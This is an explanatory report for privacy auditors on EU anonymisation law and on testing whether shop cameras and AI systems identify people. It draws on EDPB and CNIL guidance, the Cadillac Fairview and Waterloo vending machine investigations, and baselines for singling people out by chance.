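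Suppose the vendor of the shop camera stores the visitor numbers on its own servers and says its staff can't tell who "visitor 4,112" is. Even if that is true, the numbers are also personal data for the vendor when it runs the service for the shop and the shop's manager can match them to card payments. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a blog essay that mostly welcomes the guidelines, calls this rule the strongest answer to the charge that a relative test lets companies launder data.

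### Means reasonably likely to be used

The auditor needs to estimate the likely means of identification only for systems that could distinguish people but, as far as anybody can tell, haven't. If a system has already identified someone, the data aren't anonymous and no estimate is needed. This applies to an advertising company that follows people from site to site by a pseudonym, and to a shop whose screen greets a returning visitor with a personal discount.

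Identification doesn't have to be impossible for data to be anonymous. The likelihood has to be insignificant in reality, and the EDPB lists objective factors for judging it:

- the data themselves, including how unique, accurate and precise the records are;
- the setting in which an organisation releases or uses them, and whether restrictions on access are effective and permanent;
- the additional information that would make identification possible, and how likely somebody is to get it;
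- the cost and time of getting that information;
- the technology available now, and foreseeable developments.

If the law provides a way to get the missing information, as it did in *Breyer*, that route counts as a reasonably likely means.

The cost of re-identification is a weaker defence than it used to be. According to the EDPB, most documented re-identification techniques need few resources and run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time. When an attack is expensive, the expense usually comes from finding the additional information, especially if it is scattered across several places. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce that expense too. A vendor's statement that identification "would take a specialist weeks" therefore needs a date and a description of the tools the specialist would use.

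The means may also be spread over several parties. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company wants to share data with a business partner and finds in testing that a certain technique would re-identify people. The partner couldn't use the technique itself but could easily hire somebody who can, so the technique counts as one of the partner's means. The auditor has to trace every step needed to re-identify someone, whichever party would take it, and judge how likely it is that all the steps would happen.

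People who never have access to a dataset can still be part of the chain that identifies someone in it. Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping a genomic dataset from the subjects' relatives doesn't prevent the relatives' own genetic information from being used to identify the subjects. An outsider might get that information elsewhere and compare it with the dataset.

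The EDPB lists many parties who might identify a person: the controller, recipients, rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, police and intelligence agencies at home and abroad, unethical companies and cybercriminals. It adds that an assessment needn't cover all of them in every case. *Anonymisation After SRB* objects that the list still encourages companies to plan for the worst attacker they can imagine, and that the EDPB sets no threshold of evidence for including one. The objection is fair, and an auditor can partly meet it by naming the parties that have, or could plausibly get, access to the particular system, and by giving a reason for each one left out.

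### Motives, laws, contracts and labels

An auditor can disregard the assurance, often given by vendors, that nobody would want to identify the people in their data, and look at what knowing their identities would be worth. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, but incentives still matter. The value of the identified data to whoever identifies them counts to the extent that it offsets the cost and effort of doing so. The risks that person would run also count. Data can be valuable without being sensitive, as when an advertiser may pay to know somebody's hobby.

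A legal prohibition carries more weight, since the court has said that means of identifying someone don't count if the law forbids them. The EDPB treats this as a presumption that people obey the law. Evidence can rebut it, for example by showing that nobody enforces the prohibition, that the gains from breaking it outweigh the penalties, that the data are poorly protected, or that people have broken it before in comparable situations.

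In the EDPB's example, a media company wants to give data to a local authority. Identifying the people in the data would require access to the company's own servers, which outsiders can't legally enter. The company concludes that the data are anonymous for the authority because the authority obeys the law. But hackers have broken into this and other media companies' systems before, the company's security is out of date, and some of the likely intruders are beyond the reach of EU law. The data wouldn't be anonymous for intruders, so the company decides to upgrade its security and test again.

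Contracts are weaker still, since the EDPB accepts them only in support of technical measures and says they should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. *Anonymisation After SRB* argues that this is too restrictive. Careful organisations combine contracts with access controls, logs, audits, accredited users and separate storage of keys, and the essay argues that the law should recognise such arrangements as a whole.

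The board's own practice partly supports the essay. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising its users. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, September 2026) reported a lawyer's criticism that the board had accepted contract-backed anonymisation for click data that it called highly unique. In the board's letter of 5 May, its chair, Anu Talus (2026), warned that the measures depended on the specific legal setting and might not be sufficient elsewhere. The European Commission imposes and monitors this scheme, so it offers little support to a vendor with an ordinary commercial contract. For most audits, the weight given to a clause that forbids re-identification should depend on the evidence that somebody checks compliance with it.

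The GDPR's duty to be transparent prohibits calling data "anonymous" while people remain identifiable. The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) point out that the correct word in many such cases is "pseudonymised". Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that weren't anonymous, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026).

### The three criteria

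When the answer isn't obvious, the EDPB recommends a technical analysis with three criteria. They come from the Working Party's 2014 opinion, where the test was whether anybody could still single out a person, link records about the person or infer information about them. The first criterion, now called "No Record Isolation", used to be called "No Singling Out", according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The new name distinguishes isolating a record, which is a fact about the data, from singling out a person, which is a conclusion about that person.

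| Criterion | The data pass if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Five patient records give sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, and each combination is unique |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person elsewhere | A board game shop deletes its customers' names, but their purchases match lists of games that they post on a public website |
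| No inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful | Two published salary totals reveal what one engineer earns |

The patient and board game examples come from the EDPB, as reported in PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026).

For the first criterion, a record is everything the holder knows to relate to the same person. It might be several rows of a table or several photographs. A longer record is more likely to be unique. A client briefing, Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), gives the example of a staff dataset without names that lists department, seniority, type of contract and salary band. Each value is common, but there may be only one part-time director in the legal department.

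Records can be linked without matching exactly. Companies often blur their data or add random errors to prevent linkage, but the EDPB warns that noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways, and that it is hard to tell whether the errors are large enough. Data are more likely to pass the test if nobody has recorded similar information about the same people elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey, for example, may pass as long as they include no demographic details that could identify a person.

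Inference is the most difficult of the three because almost any useful dataset supports some conclusion about somebody. The EDPB counts an inference only if it is specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns a single identified or identifiable person. A meaningful inference can affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data being tested, and couldn't have come from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. Suppose a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain traits often default, and applies this to a new applicant who was never in the records. The bank has inferred something about the applicant, but that inference doesn't make the old records fail the test.

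The guidelines describe a way to tell whether an inference about a person, John Smith, comes from his own records or from those of people like him. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without Smith's records, and A the process that is supposed to make the data anonymous. The tester tries to infer something about Smith from A(D), and then from A(D′). If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the records of people like him. If it works only with A(D), it comes from Smith's own records, and the data relate to him.

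Aggregate data can also reveal information about individuals. A company might tell a manager only how many team members chose each answer in a survey. If everyone took part and nobody gave the company culture more than three points out of five, the manager knows that each of them is critical of it. Sometimes just knowing that a person's data are included reveals something about them. If somebody can work out that Alex was in a dataset of a rowing club's members, they know that Alex rows there.

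### Two ways to run the test

The EDPB allows two approaches. Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines each relevant party separately, considering its real access, resources and additional information. This is the full legal standard, but an assessor who overlooks one party's abilities may wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores differences between the parties and considers whether re-identification is possible for anyone, which may lead them to treat anonymous data as personal. A company can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one only if it finds a re-identification technique that works.

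A company may choose the simplified approach as a precaution, but the EDPB states in a footnote that third parties, such as outside auditors, can't rely on it to prove definitively that data are personal and that the company is therefore breaking the law. If an auditor re-identifies people with a database that nobody connected with the product could get, the auditor has shown only that identification is possible in theory. To refute the vendor's disclaimer, the auditor also has to show that some relevant party could plausibly do the same.

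The EDPB illustrates the contextual approach with a research institute that holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. Anyone who knows the first three facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, might learn the diagnosis. The institute assumes that the table could leak through a mistake or a hacker, despite strong security. It concludes that nobody who might get the table would know who is in it, because people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to receive a leaked copy. That conclusion is questionable, since a thief could post the table online, where people who know the patients might see it. But the institute has written its reasoning down, so an auditor can challenge it.

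A dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. A low average risk across all customers isn't enough, because one of them may still be easy to identify. In that case, the company has to treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the anonymous and personal records separately.

### When a criterion fails

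Data that pass all three criteria can safely count as anonymous, and data that fail one may still be anonymous. Failing a criterion means the data have a weakness, and the assessor has to find out whether that weakness makes it possible to identify a person.

After a failed linkage test, the assessor combines the two records and examines the combined record. Suppose the institute's table matches another dataset that gives only sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. If several people share those values, the match doesn't distinguish any of them. If the second dataset also contains a name, or another trait that only one of them has, the institute's table is personal data. In less obvious cases, the assessor applies all three criteria again to the combined record.

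If data fail the test for record isolation, the next question is whether somebody could use the unique record to single out a person, given the additional information within reach. The EDPB's example, as PPC Land retells it, is a cinema that asks its customers thirty questions and lets them answer in their own words. With so many answers, almost every completed form is unique, but the data can still be anonymous because nothing connects a form with the person who filled it in. This depends heavily on what people wrote, since a customer who mentions playing the organ before the Sunday matinee may have identified herself.

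Lawyers easily blur the distinction. Fritz and Pfleger first write that a unique record allows somebody to single out the individual and treat them differently, and later that it may contain nothing that connects it to a person outside the dataset. Only the second statement fits the cinema example. Mathematicians have run into the same problem. *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tension between a common theory of singling out and its mathematical analysis.

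### Is a unique but nameless record enough?

The Working Party wrote in 2007 that identification doesn't always require a name. *Singling Out People Without Knowing Their Names* (2016), by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, develops the point and argues that data protection law should cover behavioural advertising even when companies attach no names to their profiles. A cookie is often more useful than a name for reaching a particular person with a particular message. Nadezhda Purtova's *From Knowing by Name to Targeting* (2022) takes a similar position on what identification means under the GDPR. On this view, the harm comes from being tracked and treated differently, for example by being charged a higher price, whether or not the profile includes a name.

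The case law doesn't clearly support this view. In *Breyer*, the court asked whether the websites could find out who was behind an IP address, which suggests that identification means learning somebody's civil identity. It didn't hold that distinguishing one visitor from another was enough. *IAB Europe* came closer to the broader view, but there too the court considered how the string could be combined with further data. According to the EDPB's report (2026) on its December 2025 anonymisation event, some participants asked the board to reconsider singling out as a criterion. Others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because companies can use them to act on people.

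The guidelines count the advertising pseudonym as a means of identification, consistent with Zuiderveen Borgesius and Purtova's position on names. But under the guidelines, a unique record doesn't always identify someone, a limit that defenders of a contextual reading welcome. *Anonymisation After SRB* warns against treating singling out as "a magic word" that ends the analysis. If uniqueness were decisive, almost no detailed dataset about individuals could be anonymous, since enough columns make nearly any row unique. Medical researchers would then have to treat records as personal data even if nobody could connect them with a patient.

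The two positions are closer than they look, since both can accept that the advertising pseudonym identifies people and that the cinema form may not. The examples differ in whether anybody can trace the record back to the person. The pseudonym is linked to the same device each time it loads a page, so the company can recognize the person and act on what it knows, whereas the cinema cannot tell which customer wrote which form. An auditor can ask a vendor whether anybody could connect a person with the record when that person comes back or turns up in other data.

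The test is harder to apply when the connection to a person is short-lived or unreliable. A camera that recognises a coat for one afternoon singles out its wearer in the shop that day, and the shop could follow the wearer from shelf to shelf and change what it offers them. This would probably be identification under the EDPB's definition, because the context can be as small as a street. Someone who thinks identification requires a way to find out the person's civil identity would disagree, and the Court of Justice has not yet directly settled the question.

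### The proposal to redefine personal data

While the board was working on its guidelines, the European Commission tried to change the law they covered. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that is separate from the AI Omnibus, which added the new bans to the AI Act. The proposal would have stated in Article 4 that information isn't personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to identify the person, which on its face restates *SRB*.

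A further clause went beyond it by providing that data wouldn't become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify people. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. According to PPC Land, they argued that the clause contradicted the court's finding that otherwise anonymous data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to somebody who can identify people.

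The objection is well founded, and it matters for disclaimers. Suppose the camera's vendor collects visitor numbers for its own research and sells them to a chain of shops that can match them to loyalty cards. Under *Scania* and *SRB*, the sale makes the numbers personal data for the vendor as well. For the EDPB, it is enough that a transfer is reasonably likely and that nobody can rule out that the recipient has the means to identify the visitors. Under the proposed clause, the vendor could have made the same sale and truthfully called the numbers non-personal in its own hands.

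A commentary in the National Law Review also criticized the proposal, arguing that a narrow focus on identification may miss people whom a company can single out through a persistent identifier, even if it can never name them. It suggested adding the phrase "singling out" to any new definition, which would settle the dispute over nameless records in the statute itself. The phrase now appears only in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but doesn't bind them.

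An early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, dropped the Commission's new definition. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), France and Poland supported keeping the existing definition, although Poland remained open to other solutions. The compromise of 21 May also left out the Commission's test, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which lists it among three major GDPR reforms that the Council had deleted.

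The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament doesn't appear to have adopted a position yet. In October the campaign group noyb published *Ranking* (2026), an analysis of more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on the GDPR and online privacy. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission still have to negotiate the final text, so a new definition could return.

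Until they agree, the current Article 4(1) and the court's case law on it apply. An auditor who reports on a product now should record which versions of the definition and guidelines the verdict is based on, because either may change while the product is on sale.

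## Inspecting what the system computes, stores and connects to

Lawmakers wrote the singling-out test for data, but the vendor of a camera or a language model supplies a working system. An auditor who asks only for the stored records may find nothing that identifies anyone, even though the product recognizes regular customers. Before applying the test, the auditor has to determine which parts belong to the system and what they can do together.

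### Drawing the system's boundary

The shop camera has five kinds of parts:

- the model, which turns a picture of each visitor into an embedding;
- the stored data, such as last month's embeddings and visitor numbers;
- the tools that the software can call on, including the search for a match and the screen by the door;
- outside sources that somebody could bring in, such as card payments or a loyalty scheme;
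- the operators, meaning the shop's manager and the vendor's engineers, with whatever access each of them has.

Greeting a returning customer involves several parts of the system, so the auditor should trace one visitor's data through all of them, from the camera to the offer on the screen, and record what each part receives, stores and passes on.

Deciding where to draw the system's boundary is harder. Almost any camera can identify people if the boundary includes every database in the world, and almost none can if it includes only the model. The legal limit of "means reasonably likely to be used" helps here too. A part belongs inside the boundary if the system already uses it, if an operator could connect it with the access they have, or if somebody could plausibly obtain it at a cost that the result would justify. The auditor should record which of these applies, since a live connection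 to the till is much stronger evidence than a possible future one.

The same product may need a separate boundary for each operator, because the shop's manager may have card payment records that the vendor's engineers can't see.

### Two official methods for AI models

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the closest official guidance on applying the test to something other than a dataset. It responds to the Irish data protection authority's question of whether a model trained on personal data can be anonymous. The EDPB considers that the parameters of such a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts, may have "absorbed" personal data that somebody could later extract, even though they don't form a table in which anyone can look people up.

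Some models fail automatically because their makers built them to supply personal data about people in the training set. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice. For other models, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, given the means reasonably likely to be used: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

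These two routes need separate evidence. A filter on the output may stop a query from returning a home address, but it can't stop someone who has copied the model and runs it without the filter. The EDPB therefore wants regulators to consider direct access as well as ordinary use. They may demand more testing for a model that the public can reach than for one that only employees can. If a model resists well-known attacks, that is evidence only that it resists those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents and other evidence that the company's measures were effective, it may find that the company has breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted anything.

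France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the opinion into a working procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) begins with signs that a model may have memorised its training data. These include names or faces in the training set, rare or repeated records, and many parameters relative to the amount of data. The CNIL gives the example of a neural network that learns to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, and someone could use that difference to work out which households' data it was trained on.

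The absence of such signs doesn't clear a model. The developer usually has to attack it, starting with easy attacks and then trying harder ones. In another example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports, and finds that simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can keep testing.

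The CNIL assesses an AI system separately from the model it contains. Even if the model isn't anonymous, using the system can fall outside the GDPR if measures such as blocking access to the model and modifying its outputs make the likelihood of identifying someone insignificant. The company that builds the system must run attack tests on it in every such case. The CNIL also recommends that the company share enough documentation for its customers to verify the claim.

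An auditor can use the two routes to check most disclaimers about identification, establishing from the inside what somebody with access to the parameters, memory and databases could learn, and from the outside what an ordinary user could get the system to do. A vendor that promises "users never see who visited" has addressed only the outside route.

The CNIL warns that its criteria don't automatically transfer to other fields. This matters a great deal for shop cameras, because both methods protect people whose data trained the model, and a shop's customers were probably never in the training set. A face model could pass every extraction test and still recognise each customer, because it computes their embeddings when they walk in. The EDPB accepts that the GDPR covers personal data a company collects while using an anonymous model, but its two-part test doesn't measure what the system can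 do with those data.

Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends reassessing even a fixed dataset from time to time, because re-identification techniques improve. An AI system also needs reassessing because the system itself changes. The camera adds records whenever the door opens, an update may replace its model overnight, and the manager may connect the till. An assistant with web search can fetch auxiliary data that an outsider would otherwise have to look for. A system can also act on its results immediately, so the screen may greet a customer before anybody has looked at the records.

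The auditor's finding therefore applies only to the version, configuration and connections inspected. The CNIL recommends that providers regularly recheck their own analysis. For a camera, it would be sensible to repeat the inspection whenever the vendor changes the model, keeps data for longer or adds a data source.

### How a camera matches the same person twice

A camera system that recognises people usually detects a face or body, cuts it out of the picture, and uses a neural network to convert the cut-out into an embedding. It then compares this embedding with stored ones and counts the closest as a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

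Engineers train the network on many pictures of each person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar embeddings and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no plain meaning, such as the length of a nose, and the system compares pictures using only the distance between whole embeddings.

Face embeddings often contain 128 numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the camera stored (2, 7, 4) for a woman who came in on Tuesday. On Friday it computes an embedding y for each of three visitors and measures its distance from the stored embedding x:

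d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²)

It declares a match if d is no larger than the threshold.

| Friday's visitor | Embedding | Distance | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same woman | (3, 8, 5) | 1.7 | No match | Match | Match |
| Her sister | (4, 6, 2) | 3.0 | No match | No match | Match |
| A stranger | (6, 4, 4) | 5.0 | No match | No match | No match |

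The camera greets only the right person at a threshold of 2, her sister as well at 4, and nobody at 1. Some products measure similarity instead of distance, so a higher score means a closer match, but the threshold still determines whom the camera greets.

An operator can usually change the threshold without changing the model, and can apply the new threshold to old embeddings. A camera that recognises nobody now could therefore match last month's visitors once the threshold is loosened. If the auditor finds that only a strict threshold prevents recognition, the camera still has the ability to recognise people, and the threshold is a safeguard.

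This calculation doesn't involve names, and one appears only if somebody has stored it beside an embedding. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025) defines verification as determining whether two faces belong to the same person, and recognition as identifying somebody by comparing their face with a database of known identities. By these definitions, the shop camera verifies faces repeatedly but never recognises anyone, so its vendor could truthfully deny "facial recognition" even if the camera singled out every regular customer.

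Matching across several cameras works similarly, often using images of whole bodies. Within one camera's view, the software follows each person from frame to frame and assigns a temporary number. When someone enters another camera's view, the software computes a new embedding and compares it with those from the first camera. If two embeddings are close enough, it joins their tracks. Engineers train the network on pictures of the same people from different cameras, so that a change of angle or lighting alters the embedding only slightly. The software may also rule out impossible matches, such as one that would put a person at opposite ends of a building ten seconds apart. The shop might get a record such as "person 17: door 10:02, shoes 10:05, till 10:21", with no name attached.

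Researchers in computer vision call this person re-identification. The term can confuse auditors because re-identification means something different in data protection. Body embeddings tend to depend heavily on clothing, so they usually work better within one visit than from week to week. A tool such as Veritone Track may still follow somebody for longer if they always wear the same coat. Accuracy on benchmark pictures is a poor guide to accuracy in a particular shop, which has its own lighting, camera angles and crowds, so the auditor needs measurements from the site.

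### Cadillac Fairview's mall directories

The *Joint investigation of The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), by the Privacy Commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia, shows how much a system can store under a label such as "anonymous video analytics". Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping malls, had installed cameras behind the glass of its touch-screen maps. Its supplier, Mappedin, ran the analytics software in 12 malls in the summer of 2018, after a trial the year before. That July, a Reddit user posted a photograph of a screen in a Calgary mall displaying the terms "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer".

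Cadillac Fairview called it "facial detection software" and said that it estimated age range and gender on the spot, did not compare anyone with a database of known people, and kept only the anonymous estimates. The company also submitted a report by a professor who concluded that nobody could trace the estimates back to a customer. The professor had seen parts of the code and some correspondence about the investigation, but not the data that the directories had sent to Mappedin.

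The commissioners' staff visited both companies, interviewed employees and extracted records from a directory for forensic analysis. They also obtained Mappedin's database of everything the software had sent, which was on a server the company had taken out of service.

For each face it detected, the software cut out a picture and held it in memory for only a few milliseconds. It computed an embedding and estimated the person's gender and the probability of each of eight age groups. It sent these to Mappedin with the time, the mall, the directory, the camera and a random number assigned to the face. The database contained 5,061,324 embeddings from an unknown number of people. Mappedin couldn't explain why it had collected them, and said that the programmer responsible had left.

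The database stored an embedding beside each random number. In principle, anybody with the database could have compared the embeddings to find out which numbers belonged to the same face. Giving a new number to somebody who left and came back therefore offered little protection, though both companies described the numbers as non-identifying.

The embeddings came from FaceNet, which its developers present as a system for verifying, recognising and grouping faces. The commissioners concluded that the embeddings were suitable for facial recognition and that Cadillac Fairview had collected sensitive personal information without valid consent. They considered that age and gender alone wouldn't have been personal information, but that combining them with an embedding, a place and a time created more than a "serious possibility" of identifying someone. They found no evidence that either company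 had used the data to identify anyone, as Cadillac Fairview has stressed. They also found 16 hours of test video, some of it with sound, and records dated as late as 3 August, although the company said it had stopped using the software on 31 July.

Cadillac Fairview rejected the findings and still maintained that it had collected no personal information. It had already switched off the software, and it deleted the embeddings and recordings that it didn't need for legal purposes. The company promised to obtain adequate consent if it ever used the software again, but it called the recommendation to ask visitors for express permission speculative and wouldn't commit to it.

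The same investigation cleared Cadillac Fairview's system for tracking phones through their Wi-Fi signals. The supplier, Aislelabs, scrambled each phone's hardware address, replaced the result with a random identifier, and located the phone only to a zone containing several shops. The commissioners first thought Cadillac Fairview linked these locations to the accounts of people who logged in to the free Wi-Fi. They changed their conclusion when the company explained, and Aislelabs confirmed, that it didn't. Aislelabs offered a function that would have made the link, but Cadillac Fairview hadn't activated it. An auditor should record such a function separately from what the system does now. A European regulator might have been stricter about the random identifiers, since the software could distinguish repeat visitors from new ones.

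Two shoppers later tried to bring a class action over the directories. Their software expert hadn't examined any source code, running system or server logs, and had relied on the commissioners' report. The Supreme Court of British Columbia admitted that report only as context, not as proof of its contents. Cadillac Fairview's expert had experimented with the stored data and photographs of the shoppers. He testified that nobody could use the embeddings to identify a person or recover the original face, as the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario later summarized in *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025).

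The court refused to certify the class action in 2025, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal on 21 August 2026. It found "no basis in fact" for the claim that the company had recorded facial images or biometric and personal information (Booth, 2026, *BC Court Of Appeal*). The appeal would have failed anyway, because the shoppers hadn't challenged the finding that a class action was the wrong procedure. According to the Court of Appeal, neither Cadillac Fairview nor the malls ever received or used the data (Mach, 2026, *BCCA*).

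The courts were deciding whether a class action could proceed on the admissible evidence, so their rulings don't show that the commissioners misread the database. The database is strong evidence against the claim that the software kept only age and gender, but weaker evidence that anyone could have recognised visitors reliably. The commissioners relied on what FaceNet can normally do and reported no test in which they matched a known person's embeddings from two visits. Such a test would have helped to settle whether the system actually had the capability.

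### The University of Waterloo's vending machines

In February 2024 a snack machine at the University of Waterloo in Ontario malfunctioned and displayed an error message from a program called "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe". It was one of 29 machines that a contractor, Adaria, had installed two months earlier. Adaria got them from Mars, the confectionery maker, which had contracted with the manufacturer, Invenda. Students complained to the province's privacy commissioner that the machines had captured their faces without notice or consent.

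The university replied that the machines performed "face detection, not face recognition". It argued that their optical sensor had too low a resolution to count as a camera, and that the software deleted each image within milliseconds. Mars wrote that the machines couldn't capture, retain or transmit images. Invenda claimed more narrowly that the software processed the sensor's images inside the machine without storing them permanently or sending them anywhere, and that it couldn't identify anyone. A director of Adaria certified that the company held no biometric information from the machines.

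John Gayle, who investigated for the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, examined written answers, contracts, tender documents and technical manuals, but reported no test of a machine. According to the manuals, the software searched a continuous video stream for faces, extracted their features and compared them with a library of other faces to estimate age and gender. The manuals also included a sample image of photographic quality. When somebody bought a snack, the machine uploaded the time, the estimated age and gender, and the number of people present. Separate software handled payment data, and the university said nobody could match that data to the other records.

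Gayle rejected the argument about resolution. The sensors produced images at least 640 pixels wide, and he cited research suggesting that about 20 pixels across a face can be enough to identify it. A distant face would fill only a small part of the image, but customers stand close to a vending machine, and a face that fills a tenth of the width would span at least 64 pixels.

He found that the machines had collected personal information, if only for milliseconds. Ontario's statute covers the collection of information even if nobody records it, so deleting the images quickly was no defence. The collection was unlawful because selling snacks didn't require it, and the university had given no notice. Gayle also criticised the university for hiring Adaria to provide the vending service without first doing a privacy assessment. The university's account of its suppliers was unreliable. It first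 named the wrong software company, and the commissioner's office had to issue a corrected report.

The university had disputed the commissioner's jurisdiction, but it disabled the software, removed the machines and agreed to follow the recommendations. Invenda said it had deleted the data.

The case shows that Mars was wrong to say the machines couldn't capture images, but not that they did more than detection. Gayle found no evidence that the companies had kept or further used personal information after the initial capture. The alarming file name is weak evidence, because a label can overstate or understate what a system does. The university said that the program only received data from the detection software and turned them into statistics.

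Collecting identifiable data is different from identifying people, and the findings of the two investigations fall at different points between the two. The table compares both cases with a shop camera that recognizes returning visitors by their faces and greets them.

| What the system does | Mall directories | Vending machines | Shop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures an identifiable face | Yes, for milliseconds | Yes, for milliseconds | Yes |
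| Computes features from the face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps those features | Yes, about five million embeddings | No evidence | Yes |
| Compares them with an earlier visit | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |
| Treats the person differently as a result | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |

A rule against collecting facial images without consent may apply from the first row, but a rule against recognising returning customers requires evidence for the fourth. Evidence for the third row shows that somebody may have the material for recognition, and the auditor has to test whether the recognition works.

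### What to request

Documents were enough to show that the Waterloo machines captured faces, but investigators found the stored embeddings in the malls only when they copied the data. An auditor should therefore request the vendor's description of the system first, then take records from a working device and from the servers, and look for differences. If the vendor withholds an item, the auditor should note which part of the disclaimer remains unverified.

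| Request | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows: a diagram of what goes where, and a recording of the network traffic | Which data leave the device and who receives them, including transfers missing from the diagram | What the device computes and deletes locally |
| Retention: deletion settings and copies of all databases, including backups and retired servers | Whether images or embeddings outlast a visit | What the software holds in memory for a moment |
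| Identifiers: how the software creates each one and when it changes | Whether the system can link two visits | Whether embeddings or other data could link them after the identifier changes |
| Logs: matches, searches, exports and staff access | Whether anybody has already used the system to identify people | Whether the system could do so, if the log is empty |
| Configuration: thresholds, inactive functions, permissions and past changes | Whether recognition is one setting away, and who can change that setting | How well the function works once it is on |
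| Connected databases and tools: tills, loyalty schemes, Wi-Fi accounts, web search | Whether an operator can add a name or other missing information | Whether anybody has made the connection, unless logs confirm it |
| Software components: models, suppliers and version numbers | Whether the product contains a component built for recognition, such as FaceNet | Whether the product uses that ability |
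| Earlier tests: who ran them, when, how and on which version | Which attacks or matching attempts failed under those conditions | Resistance to other methods, or the behaviour of a newer version |

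## Measuring identification against chance

A success rate means little until the auditor compares it with the baseline, the rate that guessing or general knowledge would reach without the system or data under test. If nine out of ten people who enter a shop are regulars, a screen that shows "Welcome back" to everybody would be right 90% of the time without recognising anyone. A tool that picks the right person out of a million in 5% of its attempts is usually wrong, but guessing would succeed only once in a million attempts.

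### The chance of isolating someone by luck

Cohen and Nissim worked out this baseline for record isolation. They start with a predicate, a description that is either true or false of each person, such as "born on 15 March". Its weight, w, is the chance that it fits a person drawn at random from the population. A predicate isolates somebody if it fits exactly one of the n people in a dataset. If those people are a random sample, the chance of this happening by luck is:

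B(n, w) = n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1)

The predicate fits any particular person with probability w and misses all the others with probability (1 − w)^(n−1), so it isolates that person with probability w(1 − w)^(n−1). It can't isolate two people at once, so the chance that it isolates any one of the n people is the sum of their individual chances, nw(1 − w)^(n−1).

For 365 people and one birthday, w is 1/365 and the formula gives about 37%. This is the chance that somebody who has never seen the dataset can name a random date and correctly claim that exactly one person in it was born that day. Altman and colleagues calculate that three independent guesses have a 75% chance of producing at least one success, and ten have a 99% chance. An auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts came before a reported success.

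The baseline peaks when w is 1/n, and the peak stays at about 37% whether the dataset holds 365 people or 365 million. A rarer description usually fits nobody, and a more common one usually fits several people. For a dataset of 1,000 people:

| Share of the population that fits | Expected matches | Chance of exactly one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
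| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Suppose a tool writes descriptions that each fit one person in a million, and 37% of them isolate somebody in this dataset. That is about 370 times the rate expected by chance, so the tool almost certainly drew on information from the dataset. If the descriptions were birthdays, the same 37% would not be evidence of this, because chance alone could explain it.

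Cohen and Nissim reject the seemingly simpler test of whether a tool beats 37%, however rare its descriptions are, because a program that published somebody's complete record 20% of the time would stay below that threshold and pass.

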